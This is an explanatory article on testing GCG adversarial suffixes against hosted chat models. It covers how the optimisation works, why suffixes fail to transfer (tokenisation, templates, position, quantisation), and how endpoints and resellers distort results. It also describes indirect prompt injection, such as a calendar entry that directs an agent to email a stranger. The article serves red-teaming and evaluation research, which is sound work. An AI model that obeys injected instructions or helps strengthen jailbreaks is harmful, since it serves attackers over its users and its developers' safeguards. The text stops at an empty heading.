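# Testing adversarial suffixes against hosted language models

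## What an adversarial suffix is and why it is tested on models it was not built for

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that, when added to the end of a request, makes a chat model more likely to comply with something it would normally refuse. A computer search produces the string, which mostly looks like nonsense to a human reader, with broken words, stray brackets and scraps of code. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

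GCG needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the companies behind the best-known commercial chat models keep theirs private. Anyone who wants to try a GCG suffix on such a model has to build it on another model whose weights are public. The model used to build the suffix is the source model, and the model it is then tried on is the target model. If the suffix works on a target model it was not optimised for, researchers call this transfer.

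### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama models that Meta released around the time of the GCG paper had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the phrase has a probability of 0.18.

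A refusal is one of many possible continuations of a prompt. Developers train chat models so that, after certain requests, the opening words of a refusal become far more probable than the opening words of an answer. The answer can still be possible, though very improbable, and an attacker can try to raise its probability.

The user's words are also only part of what the model processes. A chat template, which is markup specific to each model, joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any other material into a single sequence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only this markup distinguishes the parts, since nothing in the model's architecture separates them. A suffix at the end of the user's message therefore enters the same computation as the developer's instructions and can affect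 every token of the reply.

### What GCG optimises

The search for a suffix needs a numerical score to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model's reply starts with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the user's request. They included the restatement because a search aimed only at the word "Sure" could succeed by finding a string that makes the model ignore the request and do something else. They decided against the more obvious score, the probability of a full forbidden answer, because a request has many acceptable answers, which makes choosing one arbitrary, and because a target written for one request can't be reused for another.

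The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L = −log p(target opening | prompt + suffix)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the target opening, given the request, the suffix and the template around them. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes a low value good for the attacker. If the opening has a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9 (with natural logarithms). At one in two it is about 0.7.

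The search begins with a placeholder, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single-token swaps, and trying them all would take too much computation because scoring each one requires a run of the model. GCG uses gradients to shorten the list. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the input. Tokens cannot change by tiny amounts, but treating them as if they could gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible replacement. For each position in the suffix, the algorithm shortlists the replacements with the best estimates. It then draws a batch of swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and starts the next round from the swap with the lowest loss. In the 2023 experiments, each shortlist held 256 tokens, each batch held 512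 swaps, and the search ran for 500 rounds.

Allowing a swap at any position made a large difference. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that GCG closely resembles, picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output exact strings of their choosing, using both methods with the same number of model runs per round. AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%.

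The formula covers only the opening of the reply. Zou and colleagues assumed that a model which has begun with "Sure, here is" will usually go on to comply, and the open models of 2023 often did. Later results are more mixed. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models, with full access to the weights, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. On requests from AdvBench, the benchmark that came with the original paper, the success rate was 62.6% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for a Llama model with one billion and 4.0% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

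Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size. A comparison of three models from three developers cannot establish this, because the models also differ in safety training and in how they compose a reply (GPT-OSS-20B writes out reasoning as well as an answer). The search was also light, with 200 rounds and batches of 100. Still, the 4.0% result is a useful warning that GCG can fail even on the model it is optimising against. When a suffix built on another model fails on a hosted model, it may have been a poor suffix from the start.

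### Why the tester of a hosted model borrows a suffix

In every round, GCG needs the exact probability that the model's reply will start with a particular opening, even one the model would almost never produce by itself. It also needs the gradient of that probability with respect to the input tokens. Getting these requires running the model on one's own hardware, or at least having full access to its internals, which security researchers call white-box access. Hofer and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send inputs to the model's API and read the text that comes back. A hosted endpoint, a web address that accepts messages and returns replies, gives black-box access, and its replies do not include the gradient.

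The idea of trying the suffix on other models seems to have come late in the original project. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had already broken Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to everyone's surprise it worked. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account by Zou, Wang and colleagues, describes the procedure as copying the queries word for word into the black-box model. The attack succeeded on about 2% of requests to Claude 2 and about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. By 2025 the method was standard enough for NIST (2025), the US standards institute, to include it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because suffixes that transfer let attackers use open-weight models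 to attack closed systems that offer only an API.

Some attacks need no access to a model's weights, so testers can attack a hosted model without borrowing a suffix optimised on another. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with one such attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes candidate prompts, a second scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the best prompts. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, where both methods could be applied directly, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of trials and GCG in 24.1%. Against GPT-5, which the team could reach only through an API, TAP still succeeded in roughly 5% of trials, while strings optimised on the small open models did not transfer. A borrowed suffix is therefore probably not the best starting point for anyone who wants the strongest available attack on a hosted model. Borrowed suffixes do save compute,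 because the search runs only once, and they allow a clean comparison between models, because every target receives the same characters.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, includes a set of GCG suffixes made on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 200 rounds and a search width of 32. If the width is the number of swaps scored per round, as is usual in GCG software, the search scored 6,400 candidate strings, compared with 256,000 in the 2023 experiments. The target opening was a general promise to help right away and did not restate the task. Zou and colleagues had reason to avoid this kind of opening. A low success rate for these suffixes would be weak evidence about what a longer search with a better target opening could find.

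### One request or many

The loss above is for one request on one model, and a suffix optimised against it may do nothing for any other request. To find a suffix that works more widely, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for many requests and searched for a single string that lowers the total. They started with one request and added the next only when the current suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start. The sum can also include losses from several source models, and adding their gradients is straightforward if the models divide text into the same tokens. For the transfer experiments, the team used 25 requests and either two or four models.

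A suffix is universal if it works across requests and transferable if it works across models. A universal suffix can make its source model comply with nearly every request it would otherwise refuse, yet fail on every other model.

A universal suffix seems to work at least as well on a given request as one tailored to it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes made for individual requests succeeded 56% of the time, while one universal suffix succeeded on 88% of the 25 requests used to build it and on 84% of 100 others. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that attacks optimised over many tasks matched or exceeded those made for a single task. Requiring a string to work in many settings may steer the search away from fragile solutions, though neither result proves this.

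The line between the two kinds of suffix is also not very firm. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, reports that suffixes made for one request on Mistral-7B worked on different requests 51.3% of the time. Suffixes with a final loss of 1.5 or more, a poor result for the search, worked 71.3% of the time. That is strange if the suffixes work as the loss function describes. The same experiments found large differences between models, which the paper attributes to insufficient safety training in the vulnerable ones. If so, Mistral-7B may comply with a fair number of these requests after almost any odd string, or after none. Sending the same requests without a suffix would give the baseline success rate needed to check this.

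When one universal suffix is tested on a hundred requests, the success rate measures how well that string works, whereas a test with a separate suffix made for each request measures how well the procedure that generated them works. For a universal suffix, it also matters whether the test requests were used in the optimisation. This made a difference of only four percentage points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the gap may be larger elsewhere.

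### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The same search serves two different attacks. In jailbreaking, the attacker is normally the user, who controls the message and wants content that the model's developer has trained it to withhold. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who plants text in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. People often confuse the two, and Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote a blog post arguing that they are not the same thing. Direct prompt injection, in which the user's own message overrides the application designer's instructions, is a borderline case.

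Hofer and colleagues give an example of the second aim. In one of their test cases, a user asks an assistant who else is coming to an event, and the assistant looks up a calendar entry that contains an instruction to email a stranger. GCG generates the strings placed before and after that instruction. The team scored the attack with a program that inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards to check whether the assistant carried out the attacker's action.

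A safety filter would have little reason to block that order, because sending an email is an ordinary task for an assistant. The harm lies in who asked for it. A success rate for injection therefore measures how often an agent obeys the wrong party, while one for jailbreaking measures how often a model produces what it should withhold from everyone. Scoring also differs, since a tester can check whether an email was sent but has to judge whether a jailbroken reply amounts to compliance. The two rates are not directly comparable, even when the same algorithm wrote the strings.

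### Who runs these tests

Academic groups run these tests to study why safety training fails, and developers run them to find weaknesses before and after release. According to NIST, the results can help developers decide how far to trust a model and what to let it do, but they hold only for a particular moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could achieve. Security firms also have a commercial interest, since their clients now put language models into products. Dark Reading's *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source* reports that academics, consultancies and AI security firms have all released free testing tools. The security company Gray Swan, for example, offers nanoGCG, a short implementation of the GCG algorithm, to people who want to check the robustness of their own systems.

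Another is Broken Hill, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox. Its author, Ben Lincoln, wanted GCG to run on consumer graphics cards and to handle common cases almost automatically. Bishop Fox's announcement, *Broken Hill*, describes the tool as generating messages to send to "another instance of the same LLM". This is a narrower claim than transfer, because the second instance has the same weights, or a compressed version of them, and differs in its surroundings. A string may still fail on that instance, so Broken Hill can try each candidate on several randomised versions of the model to discard strings that would probably fail on a copy running in a different environment or stored at a different numerical precision.

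In Bishop Fox's worked example, Broken Hill produced lists of promising strings, and a separate script fed them in combination to the program under attack. The company also suggests using the tool to build a library of strings for assessments in which the client provides no weight file. In those assessments the tester may not know which model is the target, and so cannot assume it is another instance of the model used to make the strings. Testing a suffix made on an open model's public weights checks whether the attack survives deployment if the hosted model is that same model, but tests transfer if the hosted model is private. The log of requests and replies could look the same in both cases, so the tester has to establish separately which experiment took place.

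The test has six steps. A search on the source model produces a suffix. The tester attaches it to a request and sends both to the target model's endpoint. The model replies, and a judge, which may be a simple rule, another model or a person, scores the reply. The tester then calculates a rate from many scores and uses it to draw a conclusion about the target model. An error in an early step can go unnoticed in the final result. For example, if a few characters of the suffix are altered before it reaches the target, the model may refuse every request, and the resulting rate of zero will look just like robustness.

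## How an optimised string changes on its way to another model

GCG searches over token IDs, but an API accepts text. Software therefore converts the selected tokens into text, the tester puts that text into a message, and the server converts the message back into tokens. The tokens that reach the model can differ from the ones the search selected. The text around the suffix and the suffix's position in the prompt may also differ from those used in the search. Any of these changes can stop a suffix from working, even on a model with the same weights as the source model.

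### From tokens to text and back

A tokeniser encodes text into token numbers and decodes token numbers into text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) explains that several token sequences can spell the same text, because a token can be a whole word or a piece of one. An ordinary encoder produces only one of these sequences. GCG can put any token in any position, so it can produce the others too.

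Suppose the source model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "green", "house", "plants" and "greenhouse", and the search returns the sequence "green", "house", "plants", which decodes to "greenhouseplants". The table shows how a tokeniser could encode that text.

| Stage | Pieces | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser's choice | green + house + plants | 812, 77, 2045 |
| The source model's tokeniser | greenhouse + plants | 5310, 2045 |
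| Another model's tokeniser | green + houseplant + s | 390, 18277, 82 |

The characters stay the same in both cases, but the source model now receives two tokens instead of the three that the search tested, because its tokeniser has a single token for "greenhouse". The other model receives three tokens, but the breaks are in different places. The token numbers also differ because each vocabulary has its own numbering.

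A model looks up a separate list of learned values for each token number, so "greenhouse" gives it different input from "green" followed by "house". GCG measured the loss on the original three tokens, and the loss may be much higher on the two that arrive. One type of attack, adversarial tokenisation, even leaves the characters unchanged and searches for a way of dividing them into tokens that breaks a model's safety training, but someone who can only send text to an API cannot choose how it is divided.

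### The round-trip test

A tester can check for this problem by decoding the tokens, encoding the result and comparing it with the original:

encode(decode(t)) = t

Here t is the sequence of tokens from the search. The invented suffix fails the test on its own source model, since decoding 812, 77, 2045 and encoding the resulting text gives 5310, 2045. Decoding has to come first, because encoding a text and then decoding it should always return the same text, whether or not the optimiser's tokens would survive.

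Hofer and colleagues used the test as a filter during the search, rejecting any token swap that would make the round trip unstable. This is better than checking only the finished suffix, because hours of computation may produce one that is unusable. The team also limited the search to printable ASCII characters, roughly those on an English keyboard, so that the strings would pass unchanged through JSON and YAML. Both are common formats for structured data, and chat APIs generally receive messages as JSON. The filter protects a string only against changes by the tokeniser used in the test, so a string that passes on Qwen3-4B may still be split into quite different tokens for GPT-5.

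A suffix can also pass the test by itself and still change when software joins it to the request. If the request ends in "green" and the suffix begins with "house", for example, the two words can merge into one token. The same can happen where the suffix meets the markers of the chat template. According to *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolbox for testing attacks, earlier programs missed these merges because they checked the suffix in isolation. The toolbox encodes the whole conversation at once and checks the full sequence.

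The developers compared their filter with the one in nanoGCG on 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. NanoGCG's filter rejected 54.7% of them and theirs rejected 56.4%. The extra rejections affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases as many as 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were impossible to produce from text. The average difference is small, but one bad candidate in the wrong place is enough to leave a run with a useless suffix. More striking, both filters rejected over half of the candidates, so a search with no filter could easily finish on a string of tokens that nobody can send through an API.

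In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) recommend a stricter practice, in which the attack program stores its current result at every step as text that a user could type into a chat. This also excludes control tokens, which mark roles and turns and which an ordinary user cannot insert. The team found that even widely used attack programs sometimes failed to exclude them.

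### Markers and instructions around the suffix

Even if a suffix passes the round-trip test, the text around it can differ from the text used during optimisation. GCG selects a suffix that works after one particular system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and before the specific markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. A chat API accepts a list of messages, and the server adds the markers. The tester may not know which markers it adds, or whether it also adds instructions.

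A different model will usually have a different template, but the text around the string can change even when the model stays the same. *AdversariaLLM* found that some models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, came with templates that differed from the model developer's own, or with faulty end-of-turn tokens. Some templates insert the current date, so an identical request produces a different token sequence the next day. Hofer and colleagues could run GCG on Gemma3-4B with their own software, but they could not test TAP on it because neither the server program vLLM nor any hosting company offered a compatible template that supported tool calls.

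Beyer and colleagues tested how much such details matter by running GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 requests under several reasonable configurations. They counted a request as broken if any string produced during the search succeeded. With Meta's recommended template, a strict token filter and 16-bit weights, the success rate was 77%. Hugging Face's default template raised it to 85%, and 8-bit weights lowered it to 71%. Without a system message, it fell to 47%.

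With only 100 requests, the smaller differences could be chance, but a 30-point fall is hard to explain that way. The direction is also surprising, since one might expect a system message to make a model harder to attack. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a missing or unexpected system prompt always shifts the result in the same direction.

The team ran a new search in each configuration, so these figures measure how hard it is to find a suffix there. They do not measure how well a suffix found in one configuration works in another. The loss from reusing a suffix could well be larger, because a finished suffix, unlike a new search, cannot adapt to the new configuration.

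Errors in the template can also spoil a suffix before it is sent to another model. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts each reply with a token for a blank space, which disappears when software converts the reply to text. If the target opening in the search leaves out this token, GCG has to make the model skip a token that it would almost always produce. Beyer and colleagues tested this on 100 requests. After 250 rounds, GCG had succeeded on 91% of them with the blank token and 63% without it. The mistake isn't visible in the text, so the team advises developers to compare the model's output with the target opening token by token.

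### The place of the suffix in the prompt

Some applications put the user's message inside a longer prompt, with more instructions after it. A string optimised for the end of a message then sits in the middle of the prompt. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) studied a simpler change, moving the string from one end of the user's message to the other.

The team used GCG to optimise some strings as suffixes, placed after the request, and others as prefixes, placed before it, for 100 requests drawn at random from AdvBench. They then tested each string in both positions on five open chat models of about seven billion parameters each, with no other change to the prompt. The models generated up to 512 tokens per reply, always using the most probable next token rather than sampling at random. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

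The table gives the success rates on the models used to build the strings. A request counts as broken under "Either place" if the string worked at the front, the end or both.

| Model | Prefix at the front | Prefix in either place | Suffix at the end | Suffix in either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
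| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Optimising a prefix worked better on Qwen and optimising a suffix worked better on Mistral, so neither position is best for every model. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that tests in a fixed position underestimate how often attacks can succeed. This is true for an attacker who can try both positions, but the "either place" rate allows two attempts instead of one, so it cannot be lower than the fixed-position rate. A fairer comparison would also give the fixed position a second attempt, with a different string. The gains for suffixes on their own source models were small, at six percentage points for Vicuna and no more than one for the others.

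Position made a much larger difference when the team tried the strings on other models. Suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on Vicuna for 24% of requests when placed at the end. Counting requests that succeeded in at least one of the two positions raised the figure to 73%, so the success rate at the front must have been at least 49%. Suffixes from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral also did better on Vicuna at the front, where GCG had never tested them.

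This may simply be because Vicuna complies with about half of these requests whenever strange text comes before them. Subtracting the gains from the totals shows that prefixes from the four other models, in their original position, succeeded on Vicuna for 48% to 54% of requests. It would be odd for separate searches on four different models to produce strings of such similar strength. Eddoubi and colleagues do not report success rates for random text or for the requests alone, which would help settle this. On Llama-2, by contrast, strings from other models succeeded on at most 1% of requests, wherever they were placed.

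Moving a string also changes the text around it. The tokeniser may then split the string differently where it meets that text, so the move can change the tokens as well as their position. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

Hofer and colleagues also found that position has a large effect in prompt injection. They tested three arrangements of 30 adversarial tokens around an attacker's instruction to Qwen3-4B, using simulated office tasks. About 14% of attacks succeeded with half of the tokens on each side of the instruction, compared with about 8% with all the tokens before it and 3% with all of them after it, as a suffix. The instruction was inside a document that the model had retrieved, so the result may not apply to a suffix at the end of a user's message.

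### Separating failed delivery from failed transfer

A suffix that works on the source model may fail on a hosted one because of failed delivery, meaning that the tokens or their surroundings changed on the way, or failed transfer, meaning that the suffix arrived as intact as possible and the target model still refused. The tester can look for the cause by moving the suffix towards the target in stages while keeping the requests, generation settings and judge the same. Interpreting a drop in the success rate at each stage relies on reasoning from how the systems work and from experiments on separate parts of the process, not on a study that ran the whole sequence.

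The tester first runs the source model on their own machine, once with the exact token numbers from the search and once with the decoded text. If the token numbers fail, the search did not produce a working suffix, however low its loss. If the token numbers work but the text fails, the likely cause is retokenisation.

The tester then runs the same weights, at the same precision, behind an OpenAI-compatible server on the same machine. Such a server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API but can run any model. Because the weights are unchanged, a drop at this stage points to the template, a default system prompt, a generation setting or software that trims spaces or alters characters. The tester's program and the server may also both be adding the template's markers. Since the tester controls the server, they can look for the cause in its log. *AdversariaLLM* stores every token number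 that the model receives, including those of the system message and the markers. The tester can compare such a record with the sequence from the search to find where the two differ.

After that, the suffix goes to an outside company that hosts the same weights. The tester can no longer see the tokens, so a drop in the suffix's success rate is harder to explain. The company may use another version of the template, add its own instructions, or filter requests or replies. It may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory, a technique called quantisation.

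Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, show that one suffix can affect two versions of the same model differently. They adapted GCG to search for a suffix that would make a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply while the 16-bit version refused. They used 24 requests for the search and tested the suffix on 426 others, using a language model as the judge. Without the suffix, the 16-bit version complied with 35.9% of the test requests and the 4-bit version with 44.1%. With the suffix, the 16-bit rate fell to 32.6% and the 4-bit rate rose to 46.2%.

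The gap grew from about 8 to 14 percentage points, mostly because the 16-bit version refused more often. The 4-bit version's compliance rose from 46.2% without the suffix to 80.1% with it when measured by a cruder rule that only checks for typical refusal phrases. The suffix evidently changed the wording of the replies much more than their substance.

This is evidence that such a gap can exist, but the search was designed to produce one, so it is not evidence that the gap is common. Agnihotri and colleagues tested a single model family, did not repeat their benchmark runs with different random seeds and gave no confidence intervals. They also did not look for suffixes that work only on the full-precision model. A tester who builds a suffix on full-precision weights and sends it to a host that has compressed them would most need to know about that case.

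Every stage needs its own baseline compliance rate, measured without the suffix. Quantisation alone raised compliance by 8 points as scored by the judge model, so a tester who measured only the rate with the suffix could mistake the effect of quantisation for evidence that the suffix was delivered successfully.

The tester sends the suffix to a different model only after these stages. If the success rate held up at the outside host but collapses on the new model, failed transfer is the most likely explanation. When the target is a private model, no outside host will have its weights. The earlier stages still show that the tester's software can deliver the suffix intact, but they cannot rule out a filter or hidden instructions at the new provider.

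Careful delivery cannot remove the effect of a new tokeniser either. The round-trip test checks whether the original tokens come back, and a model with a different vocabulary does not have those tokens. A tester can reduce this problem by first trying a larger model from the same family. It will often have the same tokeniser, which splits the suffix into the same tokens even though the model's weights are different. Hofer and colleagues found that suffixes from Qwen3-4B transferred much better to larger Qwen models than to models from other developers. A shared tokeniser may be part of the reason, but models in one family also tend to share a template and much of their training.

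## What an OpenAI-compatible endpoint reveals and hides

A suffix that survives conversion to text must still pass through a web service that the tester doesn't control. Many servers accept OpenAI's request format, so a tester can use one script on many models by changing the address and model name. The format specifies where each piece of information goes in the request and the reply, but whoever runs the server controls what happens in between.

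### A request and its reply

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* gives an example request that asks a model for a one-sentence greeting. The request names the model, gpt-6.2-astra, and contains a list of messages. Each message has a text and a role, which shows who it came from, such as the developer, the user or the model. The list in this example holds one user message, which in a suffix test would contain the test request followed by the suffix.

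The reply contains the greeting, an identifier, the time, a model name, the reason the output ended, and a token count. It can't be a real response to this request, because its timestamp is from March 2025, months before even GPT-5 came out. OpenAI seems to have updated the model name and kept an older reply, so the example is only a guide to the format.

A tester can add settings to the request and ask for more information in the reply. The table shows how reliable the main fields are in OpenAI's own API.

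| Field | Purpose | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Selects a model; the reply also names one | Always present, but the tester can't verify it |
| Messages | Carry the text of the conversation | Required; the server adds its own markup |
| Temperature | Sets how random the choice of tokens is, from 0 to 2 | Support for settings varies by model |
| Seed | Makes random choices repeatable | Best effort only; deprecated |
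| Token limit | Caps the length of the output | Includes hidden reasoning |
| Finish reason | Gives the reason why the output ended | Always present in a completed reply |
| Token probabilities | Show how likely each output token was | Only on request, with at most 20 alternatives per position |
| System fingerprint | Identifies the server configuration | Optional and deprecated; missing from the example |

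The token limit is easy to misjudge with reasoning models because they write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model could use up the 512 tokens that Eddoubi and colleagues allowed before writing any of its visible answer.

The endpoint returns token probabilities as logarithms, so a value of −0.69 means a probability of about one half. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, which describes the reply fields, a token outside the 20 most likely gets the value −9999. This is a placeholder, so averaging it with real values gives a meaningless result. The probabilities apply only to the reply the model wrote, so they don't supply the loss that GCG needs.

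The seed and the fingerprint once gave testers some help in repeating a result. OpenAI (2023) published sample code that sent a seed with each request and read the fingerprint from the reply, which let users notice when the servers had changed. The company has since deprecated both fields, so it discourages their use and may remove them. Other settings cause errors. For example, OpenAI's newer models reject any request that specifies how many replies to generate, even if the number is one, so a script written for an older model can fail on every request.

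### What "compatible" leaves open

An OpenAI-compatible server can accept a request and handle it differently from OpenAI. *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the manual for the widely used open-source program vLLM, gives an example. If a request omits a setting such as temperature, vLLM may take the value from a configuration file that the model's developer published with the weights. OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* describes the same behaviour in another server program. A test that relies on default settings can therefore run at different temperatures on two servers, even if both load the same model and receive the same request.

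Specifying every setting helps only if the server applies them. A server that rejects a setting returns an error, which the tester will probably notice, but one that ignores a setting returns a normal reply. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked for ignored settings on endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which they reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. They sent 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and compared the first 16 tokens of the replies. Of the 36 endpoints they classified, 6 showed no detectable response to the change in temperature. The check is short enough to run before any suffix test, although 20 prompts could miss a small effect.

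vLLM can also reveal much more than OpenAI's API. On request, it returns the full prompt after applying the chat template, the token numbers of the prompt and the reply, and a label for the version of the weights that produced each part of the output. With these fields, a tester who runs the server can see whether the suffix reached the model intact. A hosting company may run the same program and not pass this information on to its customers.

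### What the tester can't see

Some hosts add their own system prompt before the customer's messages. Mei and colleagues audited 36 endpoints, two of which came from hosts that documented this practice. The added prompt could considerably affect how well a suffix works, since removing the system message sharply lowered GCG's success rate in tests by Beyer and colleagues.

A provider may also run classifiers, separate models that check the request before it reaches the main model or the reply before it reaches the user. OpenAI customers can request moderation results, which list the categories its moderation model flagged in the input and output. These results are worth saving, but they come from a check the customer requested and may not match every filter the company runs.

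OpenAI's token counts show how many reasoning tokens the model used, but not what they contained. A suffix could change the reasoning without changing the final answer, or the model could recognise the suffix as an attack while reasoning and refuse because of it. The visible reply may be the same in both cases.

Routing adds another uncertainty, since requests for one model name can go to different machines, companies or even models. *KBF* (2026), which presents a method for identifying the model behind an endpoint, collected its reference replies through OpenRouter with the hosting company fixed and automatic rerouting switched off. A suffix test needs the same precaution, because some trials could otherwise go to another host when the first is busy.

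Eight of the 36 endpoints served weights in a 4-bit format. The baseline runs by Agnihotri and colleagues showed that this can raise compliance by itself. Hosts can also change any of these components during a test without telling the customer.

### One name, different models

A model name can be an alias or a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The provider may point an alias at a newer version at any time, so two tests that use the same alias may be testing different models. A dated version should keep pointing at the same model.

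Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* how large the difference could be for models that are now retired. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. They asked each question alone and then inside a popular jailbreak prompt, and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered.

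| Model | Question alone, March | Question alone, June | With jailbreak, March | With jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

This jailbreak raises the same measurement problem as an adversarial suffix, although it isn't one, because people wrote it. Its text stayed the same, but its success rate on GPT-4 fell by more than half in three months, while its success rate on GPT-3.5 barely changed. GPT-4's answer rate without the jailbreak also fell. The jailbreak added 57 percentage points to GPT-4's answer rate in March and 26 in June, so comparing only the rates with the jailbreak would overstate how much of its effect disappeared.

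Chen and colleagues could choose between the two versions because OpenAI offered both at the time. Someone who had used an alias throughout might have seen the success rate fall without changing their script, and might have looked for a fault in the test.

A change in style can also look like a change in ability. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between the two versions, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the later version's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. GPT-4's refusals were also shorter in June, with less explanation. A jailbreak test that searches replies for particular refusal phrases could likewise miscount refusals when a model starts wording them differently.

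*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent experiment by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The paper also criticises the drift studies it reviews because none gives the smallest change its method could detect, so a finding of no drift from such a study would be hard to interpret.

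Using a dated model version removes one source of drift, but the provider can still change the filters, hidden instructions or server software around the model without changing its name or weights.

### Testing whether the model is the one advertised

The tester may also receive replies from a different model altogether. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a way to check hosts of open models. The tester collects several replies to each of a set of harmless prompts, both from the API and from the published weights on a trusted machine. They then measure how similar pairs of replies are, by counting the positions at which both have the same character, and calculate

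distance = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the API replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. Because samples vary, the tester also has to estimate how large the distance can get by chance, by repeatedly comparing two sets of reference replies. In simulations with 10 replies per prompt, the method detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time. The alterations included quantisation and watermarking, which changes word choices slightly so that the host can later recognise its own output.

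In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies, and 11 failed. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3-8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. A failure doesn't identify the cause, which could be a mishandled setting or a different model. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

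*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse problems among "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to provide official models, often in regions the official companies don't serve, without documenting where their replies come from. The team found 17 such services in 187 research papers and examined three in detail, with eight models each. They used LLMmap, a program that asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to profiles of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a controlled check, LLMmap wrongly rejected endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and failed to detect a substituted model 5% of the time. That check covered only six endpoints, but those error rates would not explain 11 mismatches.

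In the same audit, Zhang and colleagues sent four kinds of attack, including GCG suffixes made on Llama-3-8B, to the resellers and to the official APIs. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, replies sold as Gemini-2.5-Flash output by all three resellers received lower harmfulness scores than Google's under every attack. The largest gap was on an attack that scrambles the request, where Google's replies scored 0.90 and the resellers' about 0.67. A tester who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk from the official model. For GPT-5-mini, one reseller's replies scored 0.04 under another attack and the official API's scored 0.02, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

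An identity check alone can miss differences in how a model performs. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% there and 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

### When only some requests go to another model

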